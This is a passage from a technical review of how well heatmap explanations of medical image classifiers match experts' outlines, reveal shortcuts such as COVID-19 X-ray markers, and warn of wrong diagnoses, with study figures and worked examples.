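The other common approach is to compare the map with a doctor's outline of the disease. The hit rate is the share of images in which the map's hottest point falls inside the outline. Overlap usually means intersection over union, which is the area shared by the outline and the map's highlighted region, divided by the total area they cover together. If the outline has 100 pixels, the highlighted region has 300 and they share 80, the overlap is 80/(100 + 300 − 80) = 0.25, even though the map covers 80% of the outlined disease.

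In 2022, a team led from Stanford published a comparison of heatmaps with human readers that later studies have reused. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on CheXpert X-rays. Three other radiologists then drew their own outlines and marked the single most representative point for each finding. The team compared seven heatmap methods with this second group, and Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network did best overall. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the first pair's outlines was 24% lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29% lower.

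The gap was widest for lung lesions such as nodules, where overlap was 76% lower and the hit rate 66% lower. In general, Grad-CAM did worst on small, elongated or irregular findings, as expected from its coarse grid. If an X-ray had several separate spots of disease, the map often merged them into one large area. Maps could be poor even for findings the network detected accurately. It detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map was on the device only 36% of the time.

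Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' on two findings, consolidation and atelectasis, in which part of the lung has lost its air. Radiologists probably draw the edges of such hazy areas differently, which lowers their overlap with each other. Grad-CAM's hit rate wasn't significantly higher than theirs on any finding. Chapagai and colleagues later tested two networks on X-rays from this benchmark and got hit rates of 58% for a convolutional network and 38% for a transformer, compared with 89% for radiologists. Both networks' maps scored below the radiologists even though they passed the scrambling test.

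These figures mean little without the rate expected by chance. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) tested transformers on oesophagus images in which the experts' boxes were very large, which makes chance hits more likely. The attention map with the highest hit rate, 98%, came from the least accurate model, which was right 69% of the time.

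Small outlines have the opposite effect. Cedro and Chlebus tested 11 models on X-rays of collapsed lung in which the outline covered 1.4% of the image on average. For each image, they took the hottest pixels, as many as the outline contained, and measured the share that fell inside it. That share was between 1% and 3% for every model and method, close to the 1.4% expected from random pixels, even though the models had AUROCs of up to 0.87. For the convolutional networks, one position in the Grad-CAM grid covers about 2% of the image, so the average outline is smaller than the smallest area the map can show. Larger models generally did no better.

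### Transformers and other kinds of image

Recent evidence on Grad-CAM in transformers is contradictory. Chung and colleagues compared three methods on colonoscopy images, breast MRI, images of the oesophagus and bone X-rays, and concluded that Grad-CAM is inadequate for transformers. On breast MRI its hit rate was between 0% and 12%, compared with 18% to 52% for attention maps. But *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found Grad-CAM more precise than Gradient Attention Rollout on blood cells and breast ultrasound, and Poolpol and colleagues found it among the most faithful methods on breast MRI. The studies used different tests, and Chung and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the final attention layer. The choice of layer can greatly affect the results in a transformer.

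Pretraining also affects the maps. Chung and colleagues trained two transformers to detect polyps in the colon, and both were more than 99.5% accurate. One had been pretrained on labelled everyday photographs, and the other had been pretrained to fill in hidden parts of such photographs. The first model's attention maps hit the polyp in 36% of images, and the second's in 96%. With 50 images, that difference is far too large to be chance. Hit rates can't show whether the two models used different evidence or attention maps suit one of them better.

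Heatmaps of vision-language models have done poorly so far. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared attention maps with radiologists' boxes on 637 chest X-rays, then moved the boxes elsewhere as a control. The maps never matched the true boxes better than the misplaced ones. One model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its answers hardly depended on the image and a map had little to explain.

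### When a faithful map should miss the disease

Because overlap measures plausibility, a faithful map of a classifier that relies on chest drains would score badly. A method that always highlighted the upper edge of the lung could score well even though it ignores the classifier. A low score could come from a fault in the heatmap, the classifier or both, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a heatmap method, makes the same point about its own overlap scores.

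Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell three types of brain tumour apart on MRI (*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*). For pituitary tumours, the networks were right more than 94% of the time, but the Grad-CAM peak fell on the tumour in at most 13% of images. Earlier work showed that the tumour type in this collection can be predicted from other parts of the image, partly because of how the slices were selected. The maps may be missing the tumour because the networks don't need it, though Akter and colleagues caution that their results don't establish this.

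The main experiment changed the training so that the heatmap would move with the image when the image was flipped or cropped. The hit rate over all tumours rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of the heat inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Faithfulness, which the hit rate doesn't measure, didn't clearly improve. The insertion score got better (0.73 to 0.78), but the deletion score got worse (0.36 to 0.41) and a third measure stayed the same.

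Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tried to separate the classifier's contribution to the problem from the heatmap's, using 1,345 mammogram views with a cancer. Dense breast tissue is white on a mammogram and can hide tumours. Grad-CAM peaks fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of non-dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones. A random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance hits don't explain the gap. About half of the gap came from other differences between the groups, chiefly that cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of tiny calcium specks. The remaining gap was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

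Jaheen then replaced each cancer with values from the surrounding tissue and ran the classifier again, subtracting the effect of filling in same-shaped regions elsewhere in the breast to allow for the disruption any such edit causes. The cancer affected the score less in dense breasts, so some of the heatmaps that missed it probably did reflect what the classifiers used. The maps also passed a deletion test in 94% to 99% of views, but the test was easy to pass because removing the hottest pixels only had to lower the score more than removing the coldest.

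### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Heatmaps can also be unstable. In an experiment on CheXpert X-rays, researchers subtly altered the images in ways that made the heatmap look more like a picture they had chosen, while the classifier's predictions stayed the same. Poolpol and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found heatmaps sensitive to image changes too small to see.

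The alterations were deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often heatmaps shift by accident in a hospital. The experiment matters most for audits, because an auditor who receives images and heatmaps from a developer can't treat reassuring heatmaps as proof of sound reasoning, even after confirming that the predictions are genuine.

### What a pass allows one to say

Researchers sometimes claim too much for these tests. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* found that scrambling the weights of three networks changed their Grad-CAM maps, and concluded that the maps give "reliable and model-dependent insights". The test supports the claim that the maps depend on the model, but not that they are reliable. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, a study of brain tumours, calls the same test a minimum requirement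 and says its checks are not evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures.

| Test passed | Justified claim | What could also pass |
|---|---|---|
| Weight scrambling | On this task, the map depends on what the network learned | A map that responds to the weights but marks the wrong pixels |
| Repeatability | Retraining changes the map little | An edge detector |
| Agreement between methods | The picture doesn't depend on which of these methods one chose | Methods that share a blind spot, such as a black baseline |
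| Deletion | With this way of removing pixels, the marked ones affect the score more than others | A faithful map of a shortcut |
| Overlap above chance | The map tends to highlight the place where experts see the disease | A fixed picture of where the disease usually is |

Doctors mostly want to make the stronger claim that the classifier flagged this patient because of the disease. A map that passes both the deletion and overlap tests on the same image makes that more likely, but the region it highlights may contain a drain as well as a collapsed lung. Jaheen used a more direct test, which was to fill in the disease and run the classifier again. This test requires an expert to outline the disease, but it doesn't require a heatmap.

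## Can explanations uncover a shortcut that nobody suspected?

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a marker in the image can cover the marker and run the classifier again. Auditors hope that explanations will also reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. The best-known success came in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Several had been trained on COVID-19 images from one source and images without COVID-19 from another, so every technical difference between the sources correlated with the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way and audited them.

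One collection combined COVID-19 images from an online repository of 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from the NIH. A second used sources that seemed better matched, both from the Valencia region of Spain. One hospital supplied 96,270 X-rays without COVID-19, and several hospitals supplied 1,596 with it. Even these sources differed in a way that a network could use. About 58% of the COVID-19 images were front-to-back X-rays, compared with 5% of the others.

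DeGrave and colleagues trained classifiers on each collection and used the other as an external test. The AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other, so the classifiers lost about half of their advantage over chance. Simpler networks also did worse on the external test, as did classifiers tested only on COVID-19 patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease to a radiologist.

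The researchers therefore had good reason to suspect shortcuts before they made any heatmaps. They used heatmaps, made with Integrated Gradients averaged over many baselines, to find out which ones. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19.

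They also trained a pair of networks to alter X-rays. One learned to turn an image without COVID-19 into one that could pass for a COVID-19 image from the same collection, and the other learned the reverse. Converting an image and then converting it back had to restore the original, which discouraged needless changes. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as one would hope, but often also had different markers and different brightness along the borders. When the researchers ran the altered images through the classifiers, the diagnosis reliably flipped, but this test doesn't show how much each change contributed.

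To test single cues, they edited images by hand. In one example, they swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The score of the X-ray without COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The other X-ray's score fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, but none of 1,000 swaps of random same-sized patches lowered it as much. In another image without COVID-19, they moved the shoulders to the upper corners, where shoulders tend to be in the COVID-19 images. The score rose from about 1 in 76,000 to 0.8%, which is far too low for the classifier to flag the image but a larger increase than nearly all random patches produced.

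Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of model variants, because published training instructions can lead to many different results. The choice of architecture made little difference.

The markers that the explanations highlighted were hardly a surprise, since Zech and colleagues had pointed to them two years earlier. The position of the shoulders is a better example of a cue that an auditor might not have thought of without a heatmap. An external test can't replace heatmaps for finding such cues, because some cues also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray at hospitals they had not trained on. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the training and external hospitals, part of the external score of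 0.70 or 0.76 may also come from shortcuts.

### What happens when researchers plant the shortcut

An audit of a real classifier can't show how many shortcuts it missed. To measure that, researchers plant a cue in the training images, check that the network relies on it, and see whether the explanations reveal it.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert X-rays. They marked varying proportions of the ill patients' images with a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted bar that hid part of the lower edge. They then measured how many of these added cues' pixels were among the hottest 10% of the heatmap. SHAP found the tag very well but had trouble with the lines. Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop did poorly, and Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the cue. Attri-Net,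 a network designed to show its reasoning, did best overall.

Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for auditing ordinary networks, but their test favoured the explanations. It included only images in which the cue changed the diagnosis and scored the maps against the cue's known position, so it relied on information that an auditor would have only after finding the shortcut.

Adebayo, who had earlier devised the weight-scrambling test, examined this difference with Muelly and colleagues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used hand X-rays sorted by age group, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and tied one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if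 more than 85% of these images switched to the tied class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue they added.

The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays, on a scale where 1 means that two maps are identical.

| Method | Faulty network, tagged X-ray: resemblance to a map of the tag alone | Normal network, tagged X-ray: resemblance to a map of the tag alone | Untagged X-ray: resemblance between the two networks' maps |
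|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

An auditor who knows about the tag and has a tagged X-ray will see the tag highlighted. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the maps of a network that ignores the tag highlight it too, though somewhat less. For the dog photographs, the normal network's plain gradient map even resembled the tag more closely (0.76) than the faulty network's did (0.71).

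The last column is for an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at untagged X-rays. The resemblance there is low for every method except Guided Backprop, so the two networks' maps did differ. That difference is little use to an auditor who has only one network, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The blurred background was harder still to detect, and every method did poorly on it even when the auditor knew what to look for.

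The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class's score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but only when the user named the cue, and it missed the blur. A third kind of explanation lists the training images that most influenced a decision. It also needed a test image containing the cue.

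They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). All three kinds of explanation lowered the median answer for the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. But people who saw influential training images also gave the sound classifier a 3. Among people whom the researchers had warned about possible cues, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. The participants were judging dog breeds, so the study leaves open whether clinicians would notice a medical shortcut.

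*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measured how much information explanations contain about whether a network relies on a planted cue. It found that they often contain a good deal, in forms that people often can't see. If so, part of the problem is that auditors read explanations by eye, and software might interpret them better.

### Do heatmaps highlight whatever stands out?

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, February 2026) offers a possible explanation for the false alarms. In a well-known earlier case, a heatmap method highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the network was using the watermark to recognise horses. Clark and colleagues asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not been using it.

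They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a faint watermark. In another, half of each did, so the watermark didn't help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 on similar photographs to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

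Five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a form of SHAP, highlighted the watermark on test photographs for all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark accounted for at least 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while its usefulness as a cue in training accounted for at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector. When the researchers reversed the brightness scale, so that bright areas had small values, the watermark received much less attribution, which fits the way a black baseline favours bright pixels.

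Some of this highlighting was accurate. The networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse when some photographs had one (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark affected their scores, and a faithful map should show that. But an auditor wants to know whether a network learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog, and the maps barely differed between networks that had and networks that hadn't. The experiment used everyday photographs and didn't test Grad-CAM or occlusion, but it still gives a reason to doubt any medical audit that stops at a highlighted marker. The COVID-19 audit provides stronger evidence because the researchers also swapped the markers.

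### Cues without a location

Even a perfectly accurate heatmap can fail to reveal that a classifier relies on sharpness, contrast or colour balance, because these are properties of the whole image and, unlike a marker, have no specific location.

Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels a high score for pneumonia for two reasons. The image's overall contrast, typical of one hospital's machine, adds 2 to the raw score, with every pixel contributing equally. A cloudy patch of 500 pixels in the lung adds another 0.5. The contrast adds four times as much to the score as the patch, but it adds only 2/50,176, or 0.00004, per pixel, while the patch adds 0.5/500, or 0.001, to each of its pixels. Attributions that correctly add up to the score are therefore about 26 times as large in the patch as in the rest of the image, so the doctor sees the lung highlighted.

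Patients' race may be a real example of a shortcut that heatmaps would miss. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. On X-rays the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, although experts can't see race in these images. The networks could still predict race from only one part of the body, or after filters had removed either the fine detail or the broad shapes, so there is apparently no single place for a heatmap to highlight. If race is correlated with a diagnosis in the training data, for instance because one group had less access to care, a network could use race to predict the diagnosis while its heatmaps looked ordinary.

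Nobody knows what the networks pick up in X-rays. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested whether networks could predict age, sex and race from ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and that ability did not carry over well to other institutions. The study suggests that the networks were predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Ultrasound and X-rays are different enough that this doesn't settle the question for X-rays.

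### Training a classifier to have better heatmaps

If heatmaps reveal shortcuts, correcting the heatmap during training should correct the classifier. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using cues with no clear location. In one task, 90% of the training patients with pneumonia had X-rays taken in the same direction (front to back or back to front), and the test images reversed this pattern. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.20, far worse than guessing, compared with 0.76 when the direction was unrelated to the disease.

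The researchers then trained networks using boxes that experts had drawn around the pneumonia. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons penalise attributions outside the box. ActDiff penalises any difference between the network's internal numbers for the full X-ray and those for a copy with the pixels outside the box shuffled. Another method simply trains the network on the shuffled copies.

| Training | AUROC on the reversed test | Overlap of the gradient map with the experts' boxes |
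|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask produced the best maps, but its classifier did no better than chance. The best classifier came from ActDiff, whose maps were slightly worse than those of the ordinary network. An auditor choosing among these five by their heatmaps would have picked the wrong one. In a second task, where the hospital was correlated with an enlarged heart, GradMask and ActDiff improved both the maps and the scores. But training on shuffled copies gave the highest score (0.77, up from 0.70) without clearly improving the maps.

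Viviano and colleagues also made artificial images in which the cue was a small box in a corner, and on these images better maps did go with better scores. This fits the idea that heatmaps are mainly useful for cues with a distinct location. The X-ray datasets were small and the reversals were extreme. The researchers call for tests in other settings before anyone draws strong conclusions.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, November 2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted a cue to the correct label, which was a coloured square, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. Methods that correct the attributions raised the share falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the cue by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies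 with the background removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it helped less with the tint, which also colours the clothing. These gains are probably a little overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each correction by its result on the same kind of test.

If a developer has trained a network to produce maps centred on the disease, auditors cannot treat those maps as evidence that the network uses the disease to classify images.

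### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

Software can also look for a pattern across all the maps of a dataset. OSCAR (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, December 2025) does this for a characteristic such as sex. It trains two more networks alongside the one being audited. One learns the same diagnosis from data in which the disease is equally common in men and women. The other learns to recognise sex.

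For each of the three networks, the software makes a heatmap of every test image, divides each map into regions and ranks the regions from hottest to coldest. A network's profile is the median rank of each region across all images. OSCAR then calculates how closely the audited network's profile follows the sex network's, after subtracting what the balanced network's profile can account for. The result is a partial correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

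For fluid around the lung on CheXpert X-rays, the researchers made an extreme training set in which 4,975 of 5,000 ill patients were women and 4,975 of 5,000 healthy ones were men. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the image. It fell towards zero as they made the training set more balanced. The method worked even though the signs of sex on an X-ray are probably spread over much of the chest.

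Achara and colleagues also confirmed that a network can contain information about sex without relying on it. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the biased network's internal numbers with an AUROC of 0.92, and from the balanced network's with an AUROC of 0.91. Yet the balanced network did much better on its worst group of patients than the biased network did on its own worst group.

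OSCAR can't find a shortcut that nobody suspected, because the auditor has to name the characteristic and have it on record for every patient. It also requires training two extra networks. With those patient records, the auditor could instead compare the classifier's accuracy for ill and healthy men and women directly, and this simpler comparison revealed the bias in the same experiments. The maps add a rough indication of where the cue is.

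An older method doesn't require anyone to name a suspected cue first. It groups similar heatmaps so that a person can look through the groups for a recurring oddity. The method depends on heatmaps differing when a network uses a cue, which Clark and colleagues dispute.

Another option is to search the data for shortcuts without using the classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can distinguish the COVID-19 images in a collection from the others, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. Detectors could do this in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method can find cues that no heatmap would show, but only if somebody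 has built a detector for them.

### Audits with counterfactual images

Counterfactual images come closest to revealing unsuspected shortcuts, because they can show a change that affects the whole image. The changes should be minimal, realistic and meaningful, according to *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, is the most thorough audit of this kind and examined five classifiers of skin images. Their task was to tell melanomas from spots that look like them, according to the journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

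The audit begins with an image generator, a network that receives a photograph and returns an altered copy. Its training lowers a loss with three parts:

loss = distance from the desired score + lack of realism + amount of change.

The classifier under audit supplies the score, and its weights stay fixed. A second network, trained to tell generated photographs from real ones, measures realism. The last part keeps the copy close to the original, so that it still shows the same spot on the same skin. The image-altering networks in the COVID-19 study had no such link to a classifier, so they learned the differences between two sets of images whether or not any classifier used them. With this method, the same photograph can change differently for different classifiers.

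Dermatologists then compare the copies that a classifier scores as more likely to be melanoma with those it scores as less likely, and describe the differences in medical terms. A single pair is weak evidence, but if the spot is darker in most of the high-scoring copies, the classifier probably responds to dark pigment.

The audit found that the classifiers relied partly on patterns of pigment that dermatologists use too. They also relied on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which nobody had reported before. Colour balance depends on the camera and the light, so it is a plausible shortcut, and a heatmap can't show a shortcut of this kind. Skin texture is less clearly a shortcut. Sun damage changes the skin and also raises the risk of melanoma, so texture could be legitimate evidence for a classifier to use.

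Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says the approach could also serve radiology and pathology. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar combination of generated images and expert review at Google. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) applies counterfactual images to tissue samples, using diffusion models, a newer type of image generator.

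The weak point is the generator, which can make changes that don't affect the classifier's score. Suppose the melanomas in its training photographs tend to be on pinker skin. To produce a realistic melanoma, the generator may turn the skin pink, even if the classifier ignores skin colour. It might also reach the desired score through changes too small to see, while the visible ones contribute little. And it may be unable to draw some cue that the classifier uses, so the dermatologists never see that cue.

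The counterfactual images, like the heatmaps in the COVID-19 study, can therefore suggest possible shortcuts, but each one needs its own test. An auditor can test colour balance by shifting it in real photographs with ordinary editing software, leaving everything else alone, and running the classifier again. Skin texture is harder to test, because the obvious tool for changing it realistically is another image generator.

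## Can a heatmap warn that a particular diagnosis is wrong?

A doctor with a flagged X-ray wants to know whether that one flag is wrong. Researchers call this failure detection, which means ranking individual decisions by how likely they are to be wrong, without knowing the true answers. The classifier's own confidence is an obvious warning signal and takes almost no extra computation, so a heatmap is worth using here only if it adds information that confidence doesn't provide.

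### How to score a warning signal

In the hospital example from the beginning, the classifier flagged 140 patients, 45 rightly and 95 wrongly. Pairing each right flag with each wrong one gives 45 × 95 = 4,275 pairs. The usual measure of a warning signal is the share of these pairs in which the right flag gets the higher value. This is also an AUROC, but it is written AUROC_f because it measures how well the signal separates right decisions from wrong ones, rather than ill patients from healthy ones. A signal with an AUROC_f of 0.65 would order about 2,780 of the pairs correctly. A useless signal has an AUROC_f of 0.5, and a signal with a lower value tends to rank wrong flags above right ones.

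A second measure is closer to what a hospital would do. It sorts the decisions by the signal, keeps the top share (the coverage) and records what fraction of those are wrong (the risk). If the doctor used a useless signal to keep 70 of the 140 flags, about 48 of them would be false, the same 68% as before. A good signal would leave fewer false flags. Averaging the risk over every level of coverage gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better.

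### A test in the United States and Vietnam

Chapagai and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on 76,491 NIH X-rays, then tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network decided whether each of 12 possible findings was present in each X-ray, or eight at Stanford, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were false, depending on the network and the site, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

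They needed a way to turn a heatmap into a number. Overlap with the disease wouldn't work, because a false flag has no disease to overlap with. They measured how strongly the map concentrates on the chest, which software can outline on any X-ray:

*E* = (share of the attribution that falls on the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers).

If the chest covers 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, *E* is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5. An evenly spread map has an *E* of 1, and a map centred on a marker in the corner has an *E* below 1. Dividing by the area matters because the chest fills more of the image at some hospitals than at others.

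For confidence, they used the distance between the score *p* and the threshold *t*, on a scale that stretches out scores near 0 and 1:

*m* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)).

With a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.31 has a margin of 0.05, while a score of 0.9 has a margin of 3.0. The third signal was how closely the score for an X-ray agreed with the score for its mirror image. Finally, they used half of the NIH test patients to fit one formula that combines confidence and mirror agreement, and another that also includes *E* from the Grad-CAM map. The table gives the AUROC_f for flags from patients not used in the fitting.

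| Network | Site | Confidence | Mirror agreement | Heatmap (*E*) | Confidence and mirror | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | NIH | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Convolutional | Stanford | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Convolutional | Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer | NIH | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer | Stanford | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
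| Transformer | Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

The network's confidence was a modest signal that a diagnosis was wrong, and the heatmap was almost useless in most cases. Adding the heatmap never improved failure detection for flags by more than 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

The maps also located findings on the Stanford X-rays less often than radiologists did (at best 58% of the time, compared with 89%), and their success varied widely by finding. The peak of the convolutional network's map fell on an enlarged heart 96% of the time in the NIH X-rays, but on a thickened lung lining only 5% of the time in the Hanoi X-rays.

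### A link that reversed between hospitals

In Hanoi, the heatmap contained some information about the convolutional network's flags (AUROC_f 0.618), but adding it made failure detection worse. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more chest-centred maps were slightly more often wrong, so the formula learned to treat a chest-centred map as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with chest-centred maps were more often right, but the formula still treated them as more likely to be wrong. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction between the two sites, so the reversal wasn't specific to Grad-CAM.

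Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings the network flagged. In Hanoi, it flagged infiltration, a hazy shadow in the lung, on 195 X-rays, but the radiologists saw it on only 58 of all 3,000, so at least 137 of those flags were false. Maps for infiltration were also less centred on the chest than maps for an enlarged heart, with a median *E* of 1.33 against 1.94. A low *E* was therefore partly a sign that the flag was for infiltration, and those flags were usually wrong. When Chapagai and colleagues compared only flags for the same finding, the heatmap's median AUROC_f was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

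A hospital could try to repair the formula by refitting it on its own patients. In Hanoi this gave the heatmap a positive weight, as it should, but the gain for flags was only 0.009, which chance could explain.

Even at the site where the heatmap did best, confidence would have served a radiologist better. The convolutional network produced 1,160 flags in Hanoi, of which 656 (56.6%) were false. Suppose a radiologist had time for only half of them:

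| Flags kept | False | Right | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 580 at random | about 328 | about 252 | 56.6% |
| The 580 with the most chest-centred maps | about 292 | about 288 | 50.3% |
| The 580 with the highest confidence | about 244 | about 336 | 42.1% |

Sorting by confidence still leaves about 168 real findings in the unread half, so it is safer for deciding which flags to read first than for discarding the rest. At the NIH, choosing the half with the most chest-centred maps was slightly worse than choosing at random.

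### Why a false flag has a convincing map

A confident false flag needs strong evidence for the finding in the image, usually in the chest, such as a fold of skin mistaken for the edge of a collapsed lung. Grad-CAM on a convolutional network only maps the evidence that makes up the score, so it highlights the fold. The network's maps had a median *E* between 1.55 and 1.67 for both right and wrong flags. Fewer than 3% of its flags had a map with an *E* below 1, so the maps rarely pointed away from the chest, which would have been an obvious sign of error.

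Among flags, the heatmap was nearly unrelated to confidence, with correlations no stronger than 0.15, so overlap with confidence does not explain why the heatmap failed. The location of the evidence was new information, but it had little to do with whether the flag was right.

The study doesn't rule out that heatmaps could warn of a wrong diagnosis. It reduced each map to one coarse number, which counts a map as perfectly chest-centred even if it highlights the wrong lung. Disagreement between heatmap methods was large and might be a better signal. Some "false" flags in the NIH data were probably real findings, because software had extracted those labels from written reports, whereas panels of radiologists had labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images. The study also didn't have radiologists read the heatmaps. A radiologist who sees a skin fold highlighted may recognise it as a fold, which *E*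 can't capture.

### When the flag never appears

Some failures are missed findings, which produce no flag to check. Chapagai and colleagues chose each finding's threshold on NIH images and kept it at the other sites, as a hospital would if it installed the software unchanged. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), the convolutional network's sensitivity fell from 42.4% at the NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, where it flagged one of 121 X-rays with oedema. The transformer flagged none of them. Both networks still ranked X-rays with oedema above those without it reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76.

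If every score at a new hospital is lower by the same amount, the scores keep their order and the AUROC therefore stays the same, but sensitivity falls because ill patients who would have scored just above the threshold now score below it. Sensitivity did not fall for every finding. The transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 49.5% to 70.0% at Stanford.

Choosing new thresholds on a sample of local patients should correct much of this, and the researchers think labelled local cases are better used for that than for calibrating a heatmap check. Heatmaps did help flag missed findings once the formula had been fitted locally, raising the AUROC_f by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two networks at Stanford. Missed findings tended to have more chest-centred maps than true negatives, because there was real evidence of the finding but the score fell just below the threshold.

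### Contrary evidence from colon polyps

*The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) found that heatmap position was associated with accuracy. Four algorithms classified 2,133 images of 376 colon polyps as benign or premalignant. For each image, the researchers measured what share of the Grad-CAM heatmap lay on the polyp.

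All four algorithms were more often right when more of the heatmap was on the polyp. Each extra percentage point multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by between 1.013 and 1.039. For the best algorithm, which was right 79% of the time, ten extra points would correspond to about 81%. The share of the polyp that the heatmap left uncovered was a less consistent guide. The best algorithm was more often right when this share was larger, perhaps because its heatmaps highlighted a small, informative part of the polyp.

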